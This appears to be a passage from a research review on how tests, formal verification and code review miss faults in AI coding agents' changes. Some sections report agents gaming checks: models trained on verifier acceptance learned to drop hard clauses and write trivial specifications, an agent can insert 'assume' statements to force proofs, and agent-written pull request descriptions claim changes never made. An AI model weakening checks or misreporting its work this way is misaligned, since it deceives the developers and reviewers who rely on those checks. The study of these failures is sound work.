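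A database migration is a script that changes the structure or contents of stored data. Suppose the faulty refund function has been storing amounts in euros. A developer corrects it to use cents, and an agent writes a migration that multiplies every stored refund by 100. The test database contains only old refunds, so the migration passes its test. But in the live database, the corrected function has already stored some new refunds in cents, and the migration multiplies those too, turning 9,000 cents into 900,000. To avoid this, the agent would need to know when the correction reached each server. Reverting the commit would not restore the original data.

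Infrastructure as code raises the same difficulty for servers, networks and access rights. Developers describe the resources they want in files, and a tool such as Terraform compares the files with its record of what exists and makes the necessary changes. If an agent renames a database in one of these files, Terraform may delete the existing database and create an empty one. A test that builds everything from scratch would pass because there is no old data to lose. Terraform can show its plan before carrying it out, so a reviewer can notice the deletion, but the plan doesn't show whether anyone still needs the data.

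### Infrastructure changes by agents and people

*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) studied 349,156 infrastructure pull requests that developers, agents and bots opened on GitHub between January 2025 and May 2026. It classed agent work as disclosed if an agent opened the pull request or left its signature on it, and as silent if only the commits contained traces of an agent. The human group contains the pull requests with no such traces, so it probably includes some undetected agent work.

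GPT-6 Luna labelled what each change did, and the researchers used a human audit to correct the estimated shares:

| Share of pull requests that | Human | Silent agent | Disclosed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widen permissions | 9.8% | 14.2% | 9.5% |
| May destroy stored data | 8.5% | 4.5% | 1.6% |

The audit's uncertainty is too large to conclude that silent agents widen permissions more often than people, even though their figure is higher. Agents' pull requests are also about four times larger, which gives them more opportunities to change permissions, and some tasks require wider access.

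The figures on data loss seem to favour agents, but Barrak and colleagues call them tentative. The sample they used to validate the labels contained only three positive cases. GPT-6 Luna also labelled each change from its description and code, without access to the live system, so the label covers changes that could delete or replace a resource such as a database, whether or not they did.

The risk varies with the task. Among agents' pull requests that added resources to existing infrastructure, 24.1 percent widened permissions. Among those that removed resources or moved to another platform or tool, about a quarter might have destroyed stored data. The paper gives no figures for people doing the same tasks, so agents may be no more dangerous.

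In the study's strongest comparison, Barrak and colleagues matched 2,645 agent pull requests with human ones from the same repositories and similar dates. All of them changed Terraform files for Amazon's cloud. The study checked for six problems that make infrastructure wasteful or poorly organised, including oversized servers and the lack of a shared record of existing resources. Agents introduced at least one problem in 10.4 percent of their pull requests and people in 10.3 percent, a paired odds ratio of 1.02 (95 percent confidence interval 0.83 to 1.25). Among pull requests that created new infrastructure, the shares were 39.4 percent for agents and 39.8 percent for people.

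## Formal specifications that are too weak

Like a type checker, a formal proof can cover every valid input, and it can also establish a property as precise as the exact refund. But someone must first state that property in logic. A proof checker accepts any code that satisfies the statement, even if the statement leaves out what the customer needed.

### What a proof establishes

A formal specification of a function has two main parts. The precondition defines which inputs are valid, and the postcondition defines what must be true of the output for each valid input. For the refund function, the precondition could be that the payment is not negative and the fee is between 0 and 100 percent. The postcondition could be that the refund is between 0 and the amount paid.

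Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Programmers write the specification next to the code, and the verifier turns both into logical formulas that an automatic solver tries to prove. Programmers often have to help the solver, for example by stating what stays true on every pass through a loop. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts needed four person-years to verify the authorization engine of Amazon Web Services in Dafny.

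If verification succeeds for a function $M$ with precondition $P$ and postcondition $Q$, then

$$P(x) \Longrightarrow Q(x, M(x)) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

Dafny proves that the output satisfies the postcondition for every valid input, and that the function finishes and avoids errors such as dividing by zero. But the postcondition is the oracle here, and the agent's faulty version always returns a number between 0 and the amount paid, so it satisfies the specification above, and a proof of this would be valid.

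### Counting the permitted outputs

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, measure how much a specification leaves open by looking at the set of outputs it allows for each input:

$$A(x) = \{\, y : Q(x, y) \,\}.$$

They define four properties of a specification:

- It is strong if valid inputs exist and $A(x)$ contains exactly one output for every valid input.
- It is weak if $A(x)$ contains more than one output for some valid input.
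- It is vacuous if no input is valid.
- It is infeasible if $A(x)$ is empty for some valid input.

The definitions apply to functions that always return the same output for the same input, which excludes programs that use random numbers.

The table applies them to three postconditions for the refund function, with a fee of 10 percent.

| Postcondition | Refunds allowed for 10,000 cents | Refunds allowed for 999 cents | Agent's version |
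|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and the amount paid | 10,001 | 1,000 | satisfies it |
| Less than one cent from the exact amount | 1 | 2 | violates it |
| Equal to the formula, rounded down | 1 | 1 | violates it |

The first postcondition is weak because it allows 10,001 refund amounts, including both 90 and 9,000. The last postcondition is strong, but it also specifies how to round, which the shop had not decided. An author who copies the formula into Dafny therefore makes a business decision, perhaps without noticing.

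The second postcondition is also weak, because it allows a refund of either 899 or 900 cents on a payment of 999 cents, but it rules out the agent's mistake. If the shop doesn't care how the function rounds, this is the more accurate specification. A weak specification is a problem only if some of the outputs it allows are wrong.

A vacuous specification is more dangerous, because Dafny accepts any code for it. Suppose the author mixes up two signs and requires the fee to be below 0 and above 100. No number meets both conditions, so the function has no valid input on which it could be wrong. With an infeasible specification, Dafny rejects every version of the function, so the author soon notices. This happens if the shop demands the exact formula and also wants to keep at least one euro of every payment. No refund is then correct for a payment of 500 cents, since the formula leaves the shop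 only 50 cents.

### Proving that a specification is strong or weak

Silva and colleagues built a tool that produces a certificate, a file that anyone can recheck with Dafny and a small validator program. The tool works differently for strong and weak specifications.

To show that a specification is strong, the tool writes a second function that calls the original one twice with the same input, and Dafny must prove that the two results are equal. When Dafny analyses a call, it uses only the called function's specification, not its code, so the proof succeeds only if the specification allows a single answer for each input. If the specification gives the exact refund formula, both results must equal the same expression. If it only requires a refund between 0 and the amount paid, one result could be 90 and the other 9,000, so Dafny can't prove them equal.

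A failed proof doesn't show that a specification is weak, because the solver may have failed to find a proof that exists. In one example, Dafny had established that two lists had the same length and the same elements, but did not prove that the lists were equal until the certificate included a few extra lines.

The certificate of weakness therefore contains a second implementation that Dafny verifies against the same specification, and an input on which the two implementations return different outputs. For the range postcondition, the two implementations could be the correct refund function and the agent's version, and the input could be a payment of 10,000 cents.

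One certificate concerns a function that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its postcondition required only that the answer was not negative, although the benchmark that supplied the specification had labelled it strong. The tool replaced the whole function with one that always returns 0, and Dafny verified it. The original returns 462 for a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1.

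The tool finds second implementations by mutation testing, using Dafny instead of a test suite. It keeps the mutants that still verify and runs them on up to 200 inputs, looking for an output that differs from the original's. This separates gaps in the specification from equivalent mutants, which a mutation score alone can't do. Among 324 methods (Dafny's term for this kind of function) that the tool scored but could not certify by itself, 61 of the 72 strong specifications had surviving mutants, and 21 weak ones had none.

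### Labels that the certificates overturned

Silva and colleagues ran the tool on 3,910 verified methods from two collections, Dafny-Synthesis and VeriEquivBench, and it certified 91.3 percent of them automatically. The researchers completed four of the rest by hand, and a Claude Code agent running Claude Sonnet 5 completed the other 336 for about 27 cents each. Its certificates had to pass the same validator, so nobody has to trust the agent's judgement.

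In the final classification, 587 specifications were strong and 3,323, or 85 percent, were weak. That share doesn't measure how often models write weak specifications by accident, because VeriEquivBench asked a model for one strong and one weak specification per problem. The disagreements with the original labels, which affected 638 methods, or 16.3 percent, are more telling.

VeriEquivBench assigns one label to each file, so the fairest comparison uses only files with a single method. In those files, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong (70.2 percent) were weak. The label recorded which prompt produced the specification, and asking a model for a strong specification evidently did not ensure that it wrote one.

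Human annotators did better but still made mistakes. They had labelled the 218 Dafny-Synthesis specifications by whether each captured the task description. Twenty of these labels conflicted with the certificates, and in 19 of those cases the annotators had accepted a specification as strong although it allowed several outputs. Such a specification is too weak if the task has only one right answer. Both collections consist of short, self-contained exercises, which are much easier to read than the specification of a large system.

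### How IronFleet lost its duplicate check

Experts who verify whole systems also leave gaps. Silva and colleagues recount a case from *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, in which Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems in 2017. One was IronFleet, a distributed system written in Dafny. Part of it keeps copies of the same data on several servers by having every server carry out the same requests.

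IronFleet's code detected requests that a client had resent after a lost reply and carried out each request only once, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues removed the duplicate check with a small patch, and the faulty system still passed verification. A payment service with this fault could pay the same refund twice.

The original IronFleet code was correct, so its users had no reason to suspect the specification. The gap matters when somebody changes the code. An agent asked to simplify that part of the system could delete the duplicate check and still pass verification.

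IronFleet was not unusual. According to Silva and colleagues, a later tool, IronSpec, found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems, and each bug let an incorrect implementation pass.

### Proofs without a postcondition

A model that writes both the code and its specification may leave out the postcondition. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) argues that reports of "verified" code mix up three questions: whether the verifier accepts the code, whether the postcondition refers to a named specification, and whether that specification captures what the user asked for.

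They reproduced an earlier research system in which a model writes Dafny code and a compiler translates it into Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 as the model and had it attempt each problem ten times. For every solution that Dafny accepted, they checked whether at least one postcondition mentioned a function defined in a separate specification file.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
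|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Dafny accepted the code | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted code with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted code with a reference to a named specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

About nine in ten accepted solutions had no postcondition. Dafny had proved that they finished and avoided certain errors, but not that they computed the right answer. The prompt probably explains much of this, because its example function had no postcondition either. The prompt instead listed expected results in "expect" statements, which Dafny assumes are true during verification and checks only when the program runs.

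Most of the code was still good, and 92.6 percent of the attempts on HumanEval passed the benchmark's basic tests. The 99.1 percent acceptance rate is misleading because the check was much weaker than the word "verified" suggests.

The 1.9 percent should also be read with caution because, as Vempaty and colleagues point out, a missing reference doesn't prove a specification meaningless. Their check would reject a postcondition that contains the exact refund formula, because it doesn't name a separate function. It would accept a postcondition that mentions a function called CorrectRefund, even if that function returns true for every number. The figures for missing postconditions are better evidence of empty proofs than those for missing references.

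The researchers' own system enforces the reference check on every component. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5 percent of the 1,080 fully verified programs in the first set still failed hidden tests, as did 14.8 percent of the 1,545 in the second. The specifications may have missed the requirement, but the failures could also come from faults in the translation from Dafny to Rust or in the tests themselves. The study doesn't separate these causes.

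Correct code can still have a poor specification. In the second set, 1,316 programs had been verified and passed the tests. Only 535 of them, or 40.7 percent, also passed the benchmark's complete checks, which compare the precondition with a reference and run the postcondition on correct and incorrect outputs. The code in the other programs was also right, but verifying it against its specification might not catch a later mistake.

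Training can lead models to write weaker specifications. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) trained models with up to 14 billion parameters to write Dafny specifications for existing code. When the reward depended on whether Dafny accepted the result, the models learned to drop clauses that were hard to prove and to write trivial specifications, which raised the acceptance rate but lowered the quality of the specifications.

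The researchers then added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. The new precondition had to accept every input that the reference accepted, and the new postcondition had to imply the reference one. This stopped the decline, though the acceptance rate fell slightly. But most projects have no reference specification, and an agent told to keep editing until the verifier succeeds can just as easily succeed by weakening the specification.

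### Specifications that follow faulty code

A model can also write a detailed specification of the wrong behaviour. Suppose an agent reads the faulty refund function and writes the postcondition

$$\text{refund} = \text{paid} \times (100 - \text{fee}) \div 10{,}000,$$

rounded down. Dafny can prove it, and it allows exactly one output for each valid input, so it is strong by the definition above. It makes the same mistake as a test that takes its expected value of 90 from the code, but it does so for every payment.

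Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured how often this happens. They used 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests. Of these, 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. Three models each wrote a specification for every program from its code and problem description, without being told whether the code was correct. A verifier called Frama-C then checked the program against the specification. If the specification is good, a wrong program should fail this check.

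| Model | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Specification followed the code | Specification too weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% | 27 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 9.2% | 48 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.6% | 7.6% | 36 | 33 |

The last two columns divide the accepted wrong programs by cause. Following the faulty code was the more common cause for all three models, though only narrowly for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers assigned causes automatically by running each specification on test cases, and the results agreed only moderately with human judgement. The acceptance rates don't depend on this classification.

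The verifier rejected most correct programs as well as most wrong ones, often because the specification had syntax errors or was too hard to prove. The small percentages in the third column therefore don't show how much a project can trust an acceptance. If half of the submitted programs were wrong, these rates imply that about 13 percent of the programs accepted with GPT-5.5's specifications would be wrong, and about 39 percent with GPT-5.4-mini's.

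Specifications that resemble the code are also easier to verify. One problem is to count the cells in a shape that grows ring by ring. When GPT-5.5 was given the description and the correct code, it wrote a specification that built up the count ring by ring, as the description does, and Frama-C could not prove it. When it was given only the code, it copied the formula from the code, and the proof succeeded at once. Across all three models, specifications written from correct code alone verified in 22.7 percent of cases, compared with 18.5 percent when the models also had the description. If the code is faulty, a specification copied from it contains the same fault, and the verifier proves that the code meets it.

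Wang and colleagues tried having the model first reason about the description alone, then repeatedly revise its specification using the verifier's messages. The share of wrong programs for which the model wrote a specification that matched the description and exposed the fault rose from 25.0 to 29.5 percent overall, but the revisions slightly reduced it for GPT-5.5. A failed proof can mean that either the code or the specification is wrong. If the code is wrong but the model concludes otherwise, it will change the specification to fit the faulty code.

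The study switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may have lowered their scores. Fan and colleagues found better results in an easier setting, where the code had a verified version, so the models had no faulty behaviour to copy. They gave models 303 C functions whose intended behaviour was stated in words or formal notation, and the models preserved that behaviour in 92 percent of preconditions and postconditions. But only 31.4 percent of the functions passed verification, mainly because the models made mistakes in the verifier's notation and rules.

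### What the proof takes for granted

Even a proof against the right specification depends on unproved assumptions, some of which are in the source file. Dafny's "assume" statement makes the verifier treat a claim as true without proof. If an agent adds one just before the function returns, stating that the result equals the correct refund formula, the proof succeeds even though the function still computes 90. Authors can also mark a claim as an axiom or switch off verification for part of the code.

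These shortcuts have legitimate uses, for example while a proof is unfinished or when a claim concerns outside software. They are much easier to find than a weak specification, because a program can search for them. DafnyCert's validator rejects a certificate if the added proof or code contains one of these shortcuts.

Other assumptions concern the tools. People who rely on a proof have to trust the verifier and its solver. If they run the program, they also have to trust the compiler, libraries, operating system and hardware. A fault in any of these can make a verified function return a wrong result. The parts that a proof depends on but doesn't cover are called the trusted base.

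A specification can also describe the program's environment incorrectly. Silva and colleagues mention CompCert, a C compiler with a formal proof of correctness. Its model of the PowerPC processor did not limit the size of numbers in instructions, so the proof allowed instructions that the real processor could not represent. Likewise, a proof about the refund function accounts for the payment service only if the specification describes that service correctly.

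### Testing the specification

Authors can check specifications too. DafnyCert can prove that a specification is strong or show that it is weak, and it needed only 58 hours of computing time for nearly 4,000 methods. Specifications for real systems will be harder to check because the functions in those systems depend on more of the surrounding program. Strength is also the wrong goal for tasks with several right answers.

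Running the specification on examples works for those tasks as well. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) had agents write specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, in the notation of Verus, a verifier for Rust. It then compiled each specification into a program and tested whether the program accepted valid inputs and correct outputs and rejected invalid and incorrect ones. Many of the examples came from contestants' attempts to break each other's solutions.

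One problem asks for the numbers in a range to be split into pairs that have no common factor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a postcondition requiring only that the two numbers in a pair are not both even. Every correct pairing meets this condition, but so do some wrong ones. For the numbers 3 to 6, it accepts the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 6), although 3 and 6 are both divisible by 3. A program that returned these pairs could pass verification. Larger ranges often have several correct pairings, so even a faithful specification of this problem is weak in DafnyCert's sense, and only an example of a wrong answer distinguishes it from the faulty one.

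The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every example for 77.8 percent of the problems. GPT-5.3-Codex did so for 57.8 percent, but would have scored 76.6 percent if the researchers had tested only whether its specifications accepted what they should. Asking a model to judge the specifications was less reliable than running them. GPT-5.3-Codex approved 49 of the 191 specifications it had written that failed at least one example.

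A precondition needs its own test examples, separate from those for the postcondition. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example of a specification whose postcondition accepts every correct output and rejects every wrong one in the tests, but whose precondition accepts none of the required inputs. Because the example is constructed, it doesn't show how often models make this mistake.

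A less extreme precondition can cause a similar problem. If an agent requires the payment to be zero, its faulty refund function satisfies the exact formula, because both give a refund of zero. The specification is also strong, since it allows at least one input and permits exactly one output for each. Dafny would report an error if other verified code called the function with a nonzero payment, but code outside Dafny could do so without any warning.

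Proving that a specification is strong can't reveal that it states a precise but wrong requirement. In the only Dafny-Synthesis case where a specification was certified as stronger than its label indicated, the specification allowed exactly one output for each input, but it wasn't the output the task description asked for, so the human annotators were right to reject it. The postcondition that divides by 10,000 would also be certified as strong. To reject it, someone has to compare it with the shop's decision to count in cents.

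## Code review by people and by models

A reviewer who knows that the shop counts in cents can reject the faulty refund function even if nobody wrote that decision down. The automated layers can't, because each compares the code with something explicit, such as a test, a type or a specification. Review could catch changes that all the other layers accept, but only if the reviewer has the relevant knowledge and looks in the right place.

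### What a diff leaves out

A reviewer usually sees the diff (the added and removed lines with a little unchanged code around them), the author's description and the results of automated checks. In the refund example, the diff contains a division by 10,000. An experienced programmer would probably read it as a percentage calculation combined with a conversion from cents to euros. Both are common in payment code. The tests pass, and the change looks reasonable.

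Several things that would reveal the mistake are missing:

- Unchanged code that depends on the change. The shop's ledger records refunds in cents, but the agent didn't edit the ledger, so the diff doesn't include it.
- Edits that the author forgot. If the request also asked for a limit on the fee and the agent left it out, the diff has no faulty line to notice.
- The state of the running system, such as refunds that the live database already stores in a particular unit.
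- Requirements that nobody wrote down, including the decision to count in cents.

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real flaw much like the refund mistake. A change to Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code, altered how one function numbered tables. One of its callers, outside the diff, still used the old numbering, so the program could access the wrong table. The function and the caller were each consistent on their own, and a reviewer could find the mismatch only by opening the unchanged caller.

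Forgotten edits can be hard to see even when all the relevant code is in the diff. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a Python web framework. An issue asked for an option to accept only the values True and False. The agent edited the right place, adding a check that the value was one of these two, along with a test. The patch looked complete, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the check still let 1 through.

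Guo and colleagues also removed a necessary branch from 15 correct patches and asked models to review the altered patches. GPT-4.1 rejected 53 percent of them, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B rejected 7 percent. When the researchers told the models which branch was missing, both rejected all 15. The models could judge an omission once they knew about it, but they often failed to notice it themselves.

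### What people find in review

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) summarises older research suggesting that finding bugs is only part of the value of human code review. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) found that most defects raised in industrial and student reviews concerned how easy the code was to understand and change, not its visible behaviour. Beller and colleagues (2014) reported a similar pattern in two open-source projects. Bacchelli and Bird (2013) found that reviews at Microsoft also spread knowledge and produced alternative solutions, and that reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change.

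Experience with the code appears to matter. Bosu and colleagues (2015) found that the share of useful comments rose over a reviewer's first year and fell as changes touched more files. Thongtanunam and colleagues (2016) found a strong relationship between the share of a module's reviewers who lacked expertise in it and the number of defects after release. McIntosh and colleagues (2014) linked low review coverage with more defects after release. These correlations don't prove that better review would have prevented the defects, but they fit the refund example, where a new employee could read the function carefully and still not know about the ledger.

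### How often people review agents' changes

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined the same 33,596 AIDev pull requests as Russo, all from July 2025 or earlier. It found no recorded review for 61.4 percent and reviews only from other agents for 22.7 percent. People visibly took part in the remaining 15.9 percent.

This low figure partly reflects the projects in which agents were most active. Where a repository had both agent and human pull requests, people took part in about the same share of each:

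| Same repositories | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| With any recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| With human participation | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Reviewed only by people, as a share of those reviewed | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Human comments that give instructions to an agent | 25.9% | 1.6% |

How people took part differed more than how often they did. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests told an agent to do something, such as fix a failing check. Most of the rest were classed as direct review, but that category includes brief remarks such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), so it overstates how much careful criticism the changes received. Duma and colleagues did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

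A maintainer can read a change and merge it without commenting, so a missing review record doesn't prove that nobody reviewed it. But if that maintainer misses a fault, later developers can't tell from the record whether anyone considered the relevant question.

Another study, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), averages the rates of individual projects and finds that they merged 34.5 percent of their agent pull requests and 30.5 percent of their human ones without human review. It also notes that the person who started the agent is an independent reviewer if the agent counts as the author, but is reviewing their own work if the agent counts as a tool. Depending on this choice, independent review is either more common for agent pull requests than it was for human ones or much rarer.

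Whether a person finds a fault probably depends on how much their understanding differs from the agent's. If the agent writes code that uses euros for a ledger kept in cents, the person who made the request may notice the error even if they never mentioned the unit. But anyone who also believes that the ledger uses euros will miss it, whether or not they count as the author.

Reviewers who do respond sometimes put in more work than usual. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that the code had more problems, or that reviewers ask for more revisions when an agent will make them quickly.

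### What reviewers comment on

*Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026) uses a language model to sort 19,007 review comments on agents' pull requests by theme. The largest group, 38.5 percent, concerned functional correctness, logic or features. Restructuring accounted for 14 percent, documentation for 11.4 percent, style for 10.3 percent and security for 2.9 percent. The study includes no human pull requests, so it can't show whether reviewers look for different things when an agent wrote the code.

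To measure how often reviewers use knowledge from outside a change, Farrag searched 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests for names of existing files, functions and other items that the pull request had not touched. Such names appeared in 6.5 percent of comments. One comment on an agent's edit to a note-taking program read, in full, "Use rootedParentOf util function." That function already existed in another file.

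When Farrag looked up the same names in unrelated repositories of similar size, only 1.1 to 1.4 percent of the comments matched, so coincidence explains little of the result. The true share is probably higher than 6.5 percent. In a checked sample, about 82 percent of the detected references to agents' pull requests were real, but the method found only 59 percent of the real ones. These figures would put the share near 9 percent, although they depend on a small number of missed references. The method also recognises only names written as links, paths or code, so it would not count a comment saying that the ledger uses cents.

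Reviewers mentioned outside code more often in larger repositories, with the odds rising by about 35 percent for each tenfold increase in the number of code files. Comments on human pull requests showed a similar pattern. The increase could be because larger projects contain more code worth mentioning. Farrag's data don't show how often reviewers should have checked outside code but didn't, so they can't be used to measure how often review fails in this way.

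### Descriptions that don't match the code

Reviewers with little time may rely on a pull request's description, which the agent often writes itself. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions with code changes in 23,247 agent pull requests from AIDev. They scored each pull request on whether the description's length suited the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording suited the type of task. By this score, 1.7 percent had a serious mismatch.

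The researchers also read and classified 432 descriptions that matched the code only partly or not at all. Of these, 45.4 percent claimed changes the agent had not made, 22.0 percent understated the change, and 18.8 percent were placeholder or incomplete text. Understatement may be the most dangerous for a hurried reviewer, who has no reason to look for an edit the description omits.

Projects accepted 28.3 percent of the pull requests with a serious mismatch between description and code, and 80.0 percent of the others. The mismatched pull requests that were accepted took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 hours for the others. The lower acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers noticed the false claims, because Copilot produced 234 of the 406 serious mismatches and projects accepted only 3.4 percent of those. Some may have been unfinished attempts that projects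 would have rejected whatever the description, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

The estimate of 1.7 percent is also uncertain because, in a hand-labelled sample, the score flagged only 55 percent of the clearly mismatched descriptions, and 26 percent of the descriptions it flagged were not clear mismatches. The score also can't detect false statements about behaviour. If the agent wrongly described its function as returning cents, the score would not flag the error, because the description would still have a suitable length and match the kind of file and type of task.

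### Ten models as reviewers

When people don't have time to read every change, a project can use another model as a reviewer. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten recent models as reviewers. The code they reviewed came from a larger experiment in which the same models had worked through chains of requests in open-source Python projects.

For each model, the researchers chose 109 implementations that failed hidden tests or broke behaviour that had worked before. They paired each one with a correct implementation that the same model had written for the same request. Every model then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written each one. Reviewers could write and run tests before accepting the code, rejecting it or abstaining.

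Seven reviewers were lenient and accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong implementations. The other three, all GPT models, were strict and rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct ones. To combine both kinds of error in one number, the researchers used Youden's J:

$$J = \text{share of wrong changes rejected} + \text{share of correct changes accepted} - 1.$$

A perfect reviewer has a J of 1. A reviewer that rejects changes at random has a J of about 0, however strict it is. Six of the ten models show the range of results:

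| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 |

GPT-6 Astra rejected far more wrong code than Claude Opus 5.5 did, but it rejected correct code almost as often as wrong code, so its verdict gave almost no information about whether the code was correct.

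Being able to run tests didn't solve the problem. The reviewers' tests ran the code in 94 to 98 percent of reviews but usually gave the same result for the correct and the wrong implementation in a pair. Even Claude Opus 5.5 wrote tests that passed on the correct implementation and failed on the wrong one in only 12.8 percent of cases.

Some reviewers were also much more lenient with their own code, although they were not told which code was theirs. The three GPT models accepted 68 to 82 percent of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37 to 52 percent of those by other models. They also rejected fewer of their own correct ones. A likely reason is that a model tends to interpret a request the same way when it writes code and when it reviews it. For example, an agent that mistakenly thought refunds should be in euros would write a function that issues them in euros, then approve it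 in review.

### What a weak reviewer changes

An invented example shows what a low J means for a project. Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes, of which 200 are wrong. A reviewer rejects 15 percent of the wrong changes and 5 percent of the correct ones, which gives a J of 0.10, and accepts the rest. It stops 30 wrong changes and 40 correct ones, so the share of wrong changes among those it accepts is

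$$\frac{170}{170 + 760} \approx 18.3\%.$$

Without the reviewer, the share would be 20 percent. It would be about 17.3 percent with a reviewer that had Claude Opus 5.5's rates, and about 19.5 percent with one that had GPT-6 Astra's, even though the reviewer with GPT-6 Astra's rates would reject 586 of the 1,000 changes.

This calculation treats a rejected change as lost, but the author can usually revise it. Many false alarms may waste time without damaging the code. When Cuadron and Gupta told two GPT models that correct work had failed, the code still passed after about 98 percent of the unnecessary repairs. A strict reviewer could therefore be useful if repairs take little effort, but a project would still have to decide which of the reviewer's many objections to believe.

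The results may understate how well models would review ordinary changes. The wrong implementations were hard cases, because an agent had already finished its own testing and submitted them as complete. Language models had written the requests from the hidden tests, and no person had yet reviewed the requests, so some may have left a necessary detail unclear. The correct implementation in each pair shows that the same model could meet the request, but the model may have guessed such a detail correctly. Most of the projects were small, and all used Python.

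### Reviewers that search for a particular kind of fault

Models do much better on the security benchmark by Yang and colleagues, which contains 265 historical changes that introduced vulnerabilities into large projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. An agent receives the diff, the commit message and the whole repository, and lists the problems it finds. It gets credit only if it explains the cause of the known vulnerability.

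The eight models found between 32.5 and 78.1 percent of the vulnerabilities. Grok 4.6 found the most, and GPT-6 Sol found 76.2 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model with the same tools and settings, found 55.8 percent. So agents that can search a repository often find faults that depend on code outside the diff, and newer agents may be much better at it.

This task favours the reviewer more than the one in BOBA, because every change contained a vulnerability and an agent could list several suspicions and get credit if one was right. Grok 4.6's first suspicion was correct in only about half of the tasks. The researchers also ran the agents on repaired versions of the changes, and no report received credit for the vulnerability that the repair had removed. But most reports still listed other problems, and nobody established how many of these were real. The benchmark therefore measures how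 many known faults the agents can find, but not how many false alarms developers would have to read, so J can't be calculated from its results.

In 68 percent of the cases where an agent missed a vulnerability, it reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. A developer who acted on that report might repair something harmless and leave the vulnerability in place. Recall, the share of vulnerabilities that agents found, fell from about 70 percent for those with one relevant file to under 40 percent for those with five or more.

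More context doesn't always help. *AACR-Bench* (2026), a test of automatic code review that supplies models with code from the wider repository, identifies irrelevant retrieved code as a significant cause of wrong comments. Some knowledge is also hard to find in a repository. According to the *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), automated reviewers rarely raise problems of maintainability, design or documentation, which often depend on project-specific rules. It recommends writing these rules down where the reviewer can read them. For example, a line saying that all amounts are in cents would give a model the fact it needs to reject the refund function.

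### Giving the reviewer test results

Guo and colleagues studied the effect of giving reviewers test results. They used patches that GPT-5.4 had written for real issues, and counted a patch as correct if it passed the official tests for the issue. GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B judged all 122 patches correctly when they saw the results of those tests. Since the same tests defined the right answer, this mainly shows that the models could read a reliable test report. The researchers call the result an upper bound.

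A real project has no official tests for a new request, so the researchers also built a system that generates its own. It keeps a generated test only if the test fails on the old code because the requested behaviour is missing. It then runs the test on the patch and passes any undecided cases to Llama 3.1 8B, a small, old model. This system rejected 76 percent of the defective patches, but also 66 percent of the acceptable ones. That difference of 10 percentage points is no better than the invented reviewer's above.

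Of the patches that failed a generated test, 82 percent were defective, but only 30 percent of those that passed were correct, because a single test covers only part of a request. A project could therefore treat a failed test as a serious warning but shouldn't accept a patch just because it passed one. Most of the wrongly rejected patches had no decisive test result and went to the small model for review, so a stronger reviewer might have made fewer of these errors.

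### When a model judges how well a change was checked

A project might also use a model for the more modest task of judging whether the author has tested a change properly. *VeeReview* shows why that judgement may depend on how the pull request looks. The system assesses whether the work in a pull request comes with matching evidence, such as an integration test for a changed interface. A language model makes three of its four judgements, and a fixed rule decides the fourth, whether changed program logic has a unit test. The rule uses only the files, so the wording of the description can't affect it.

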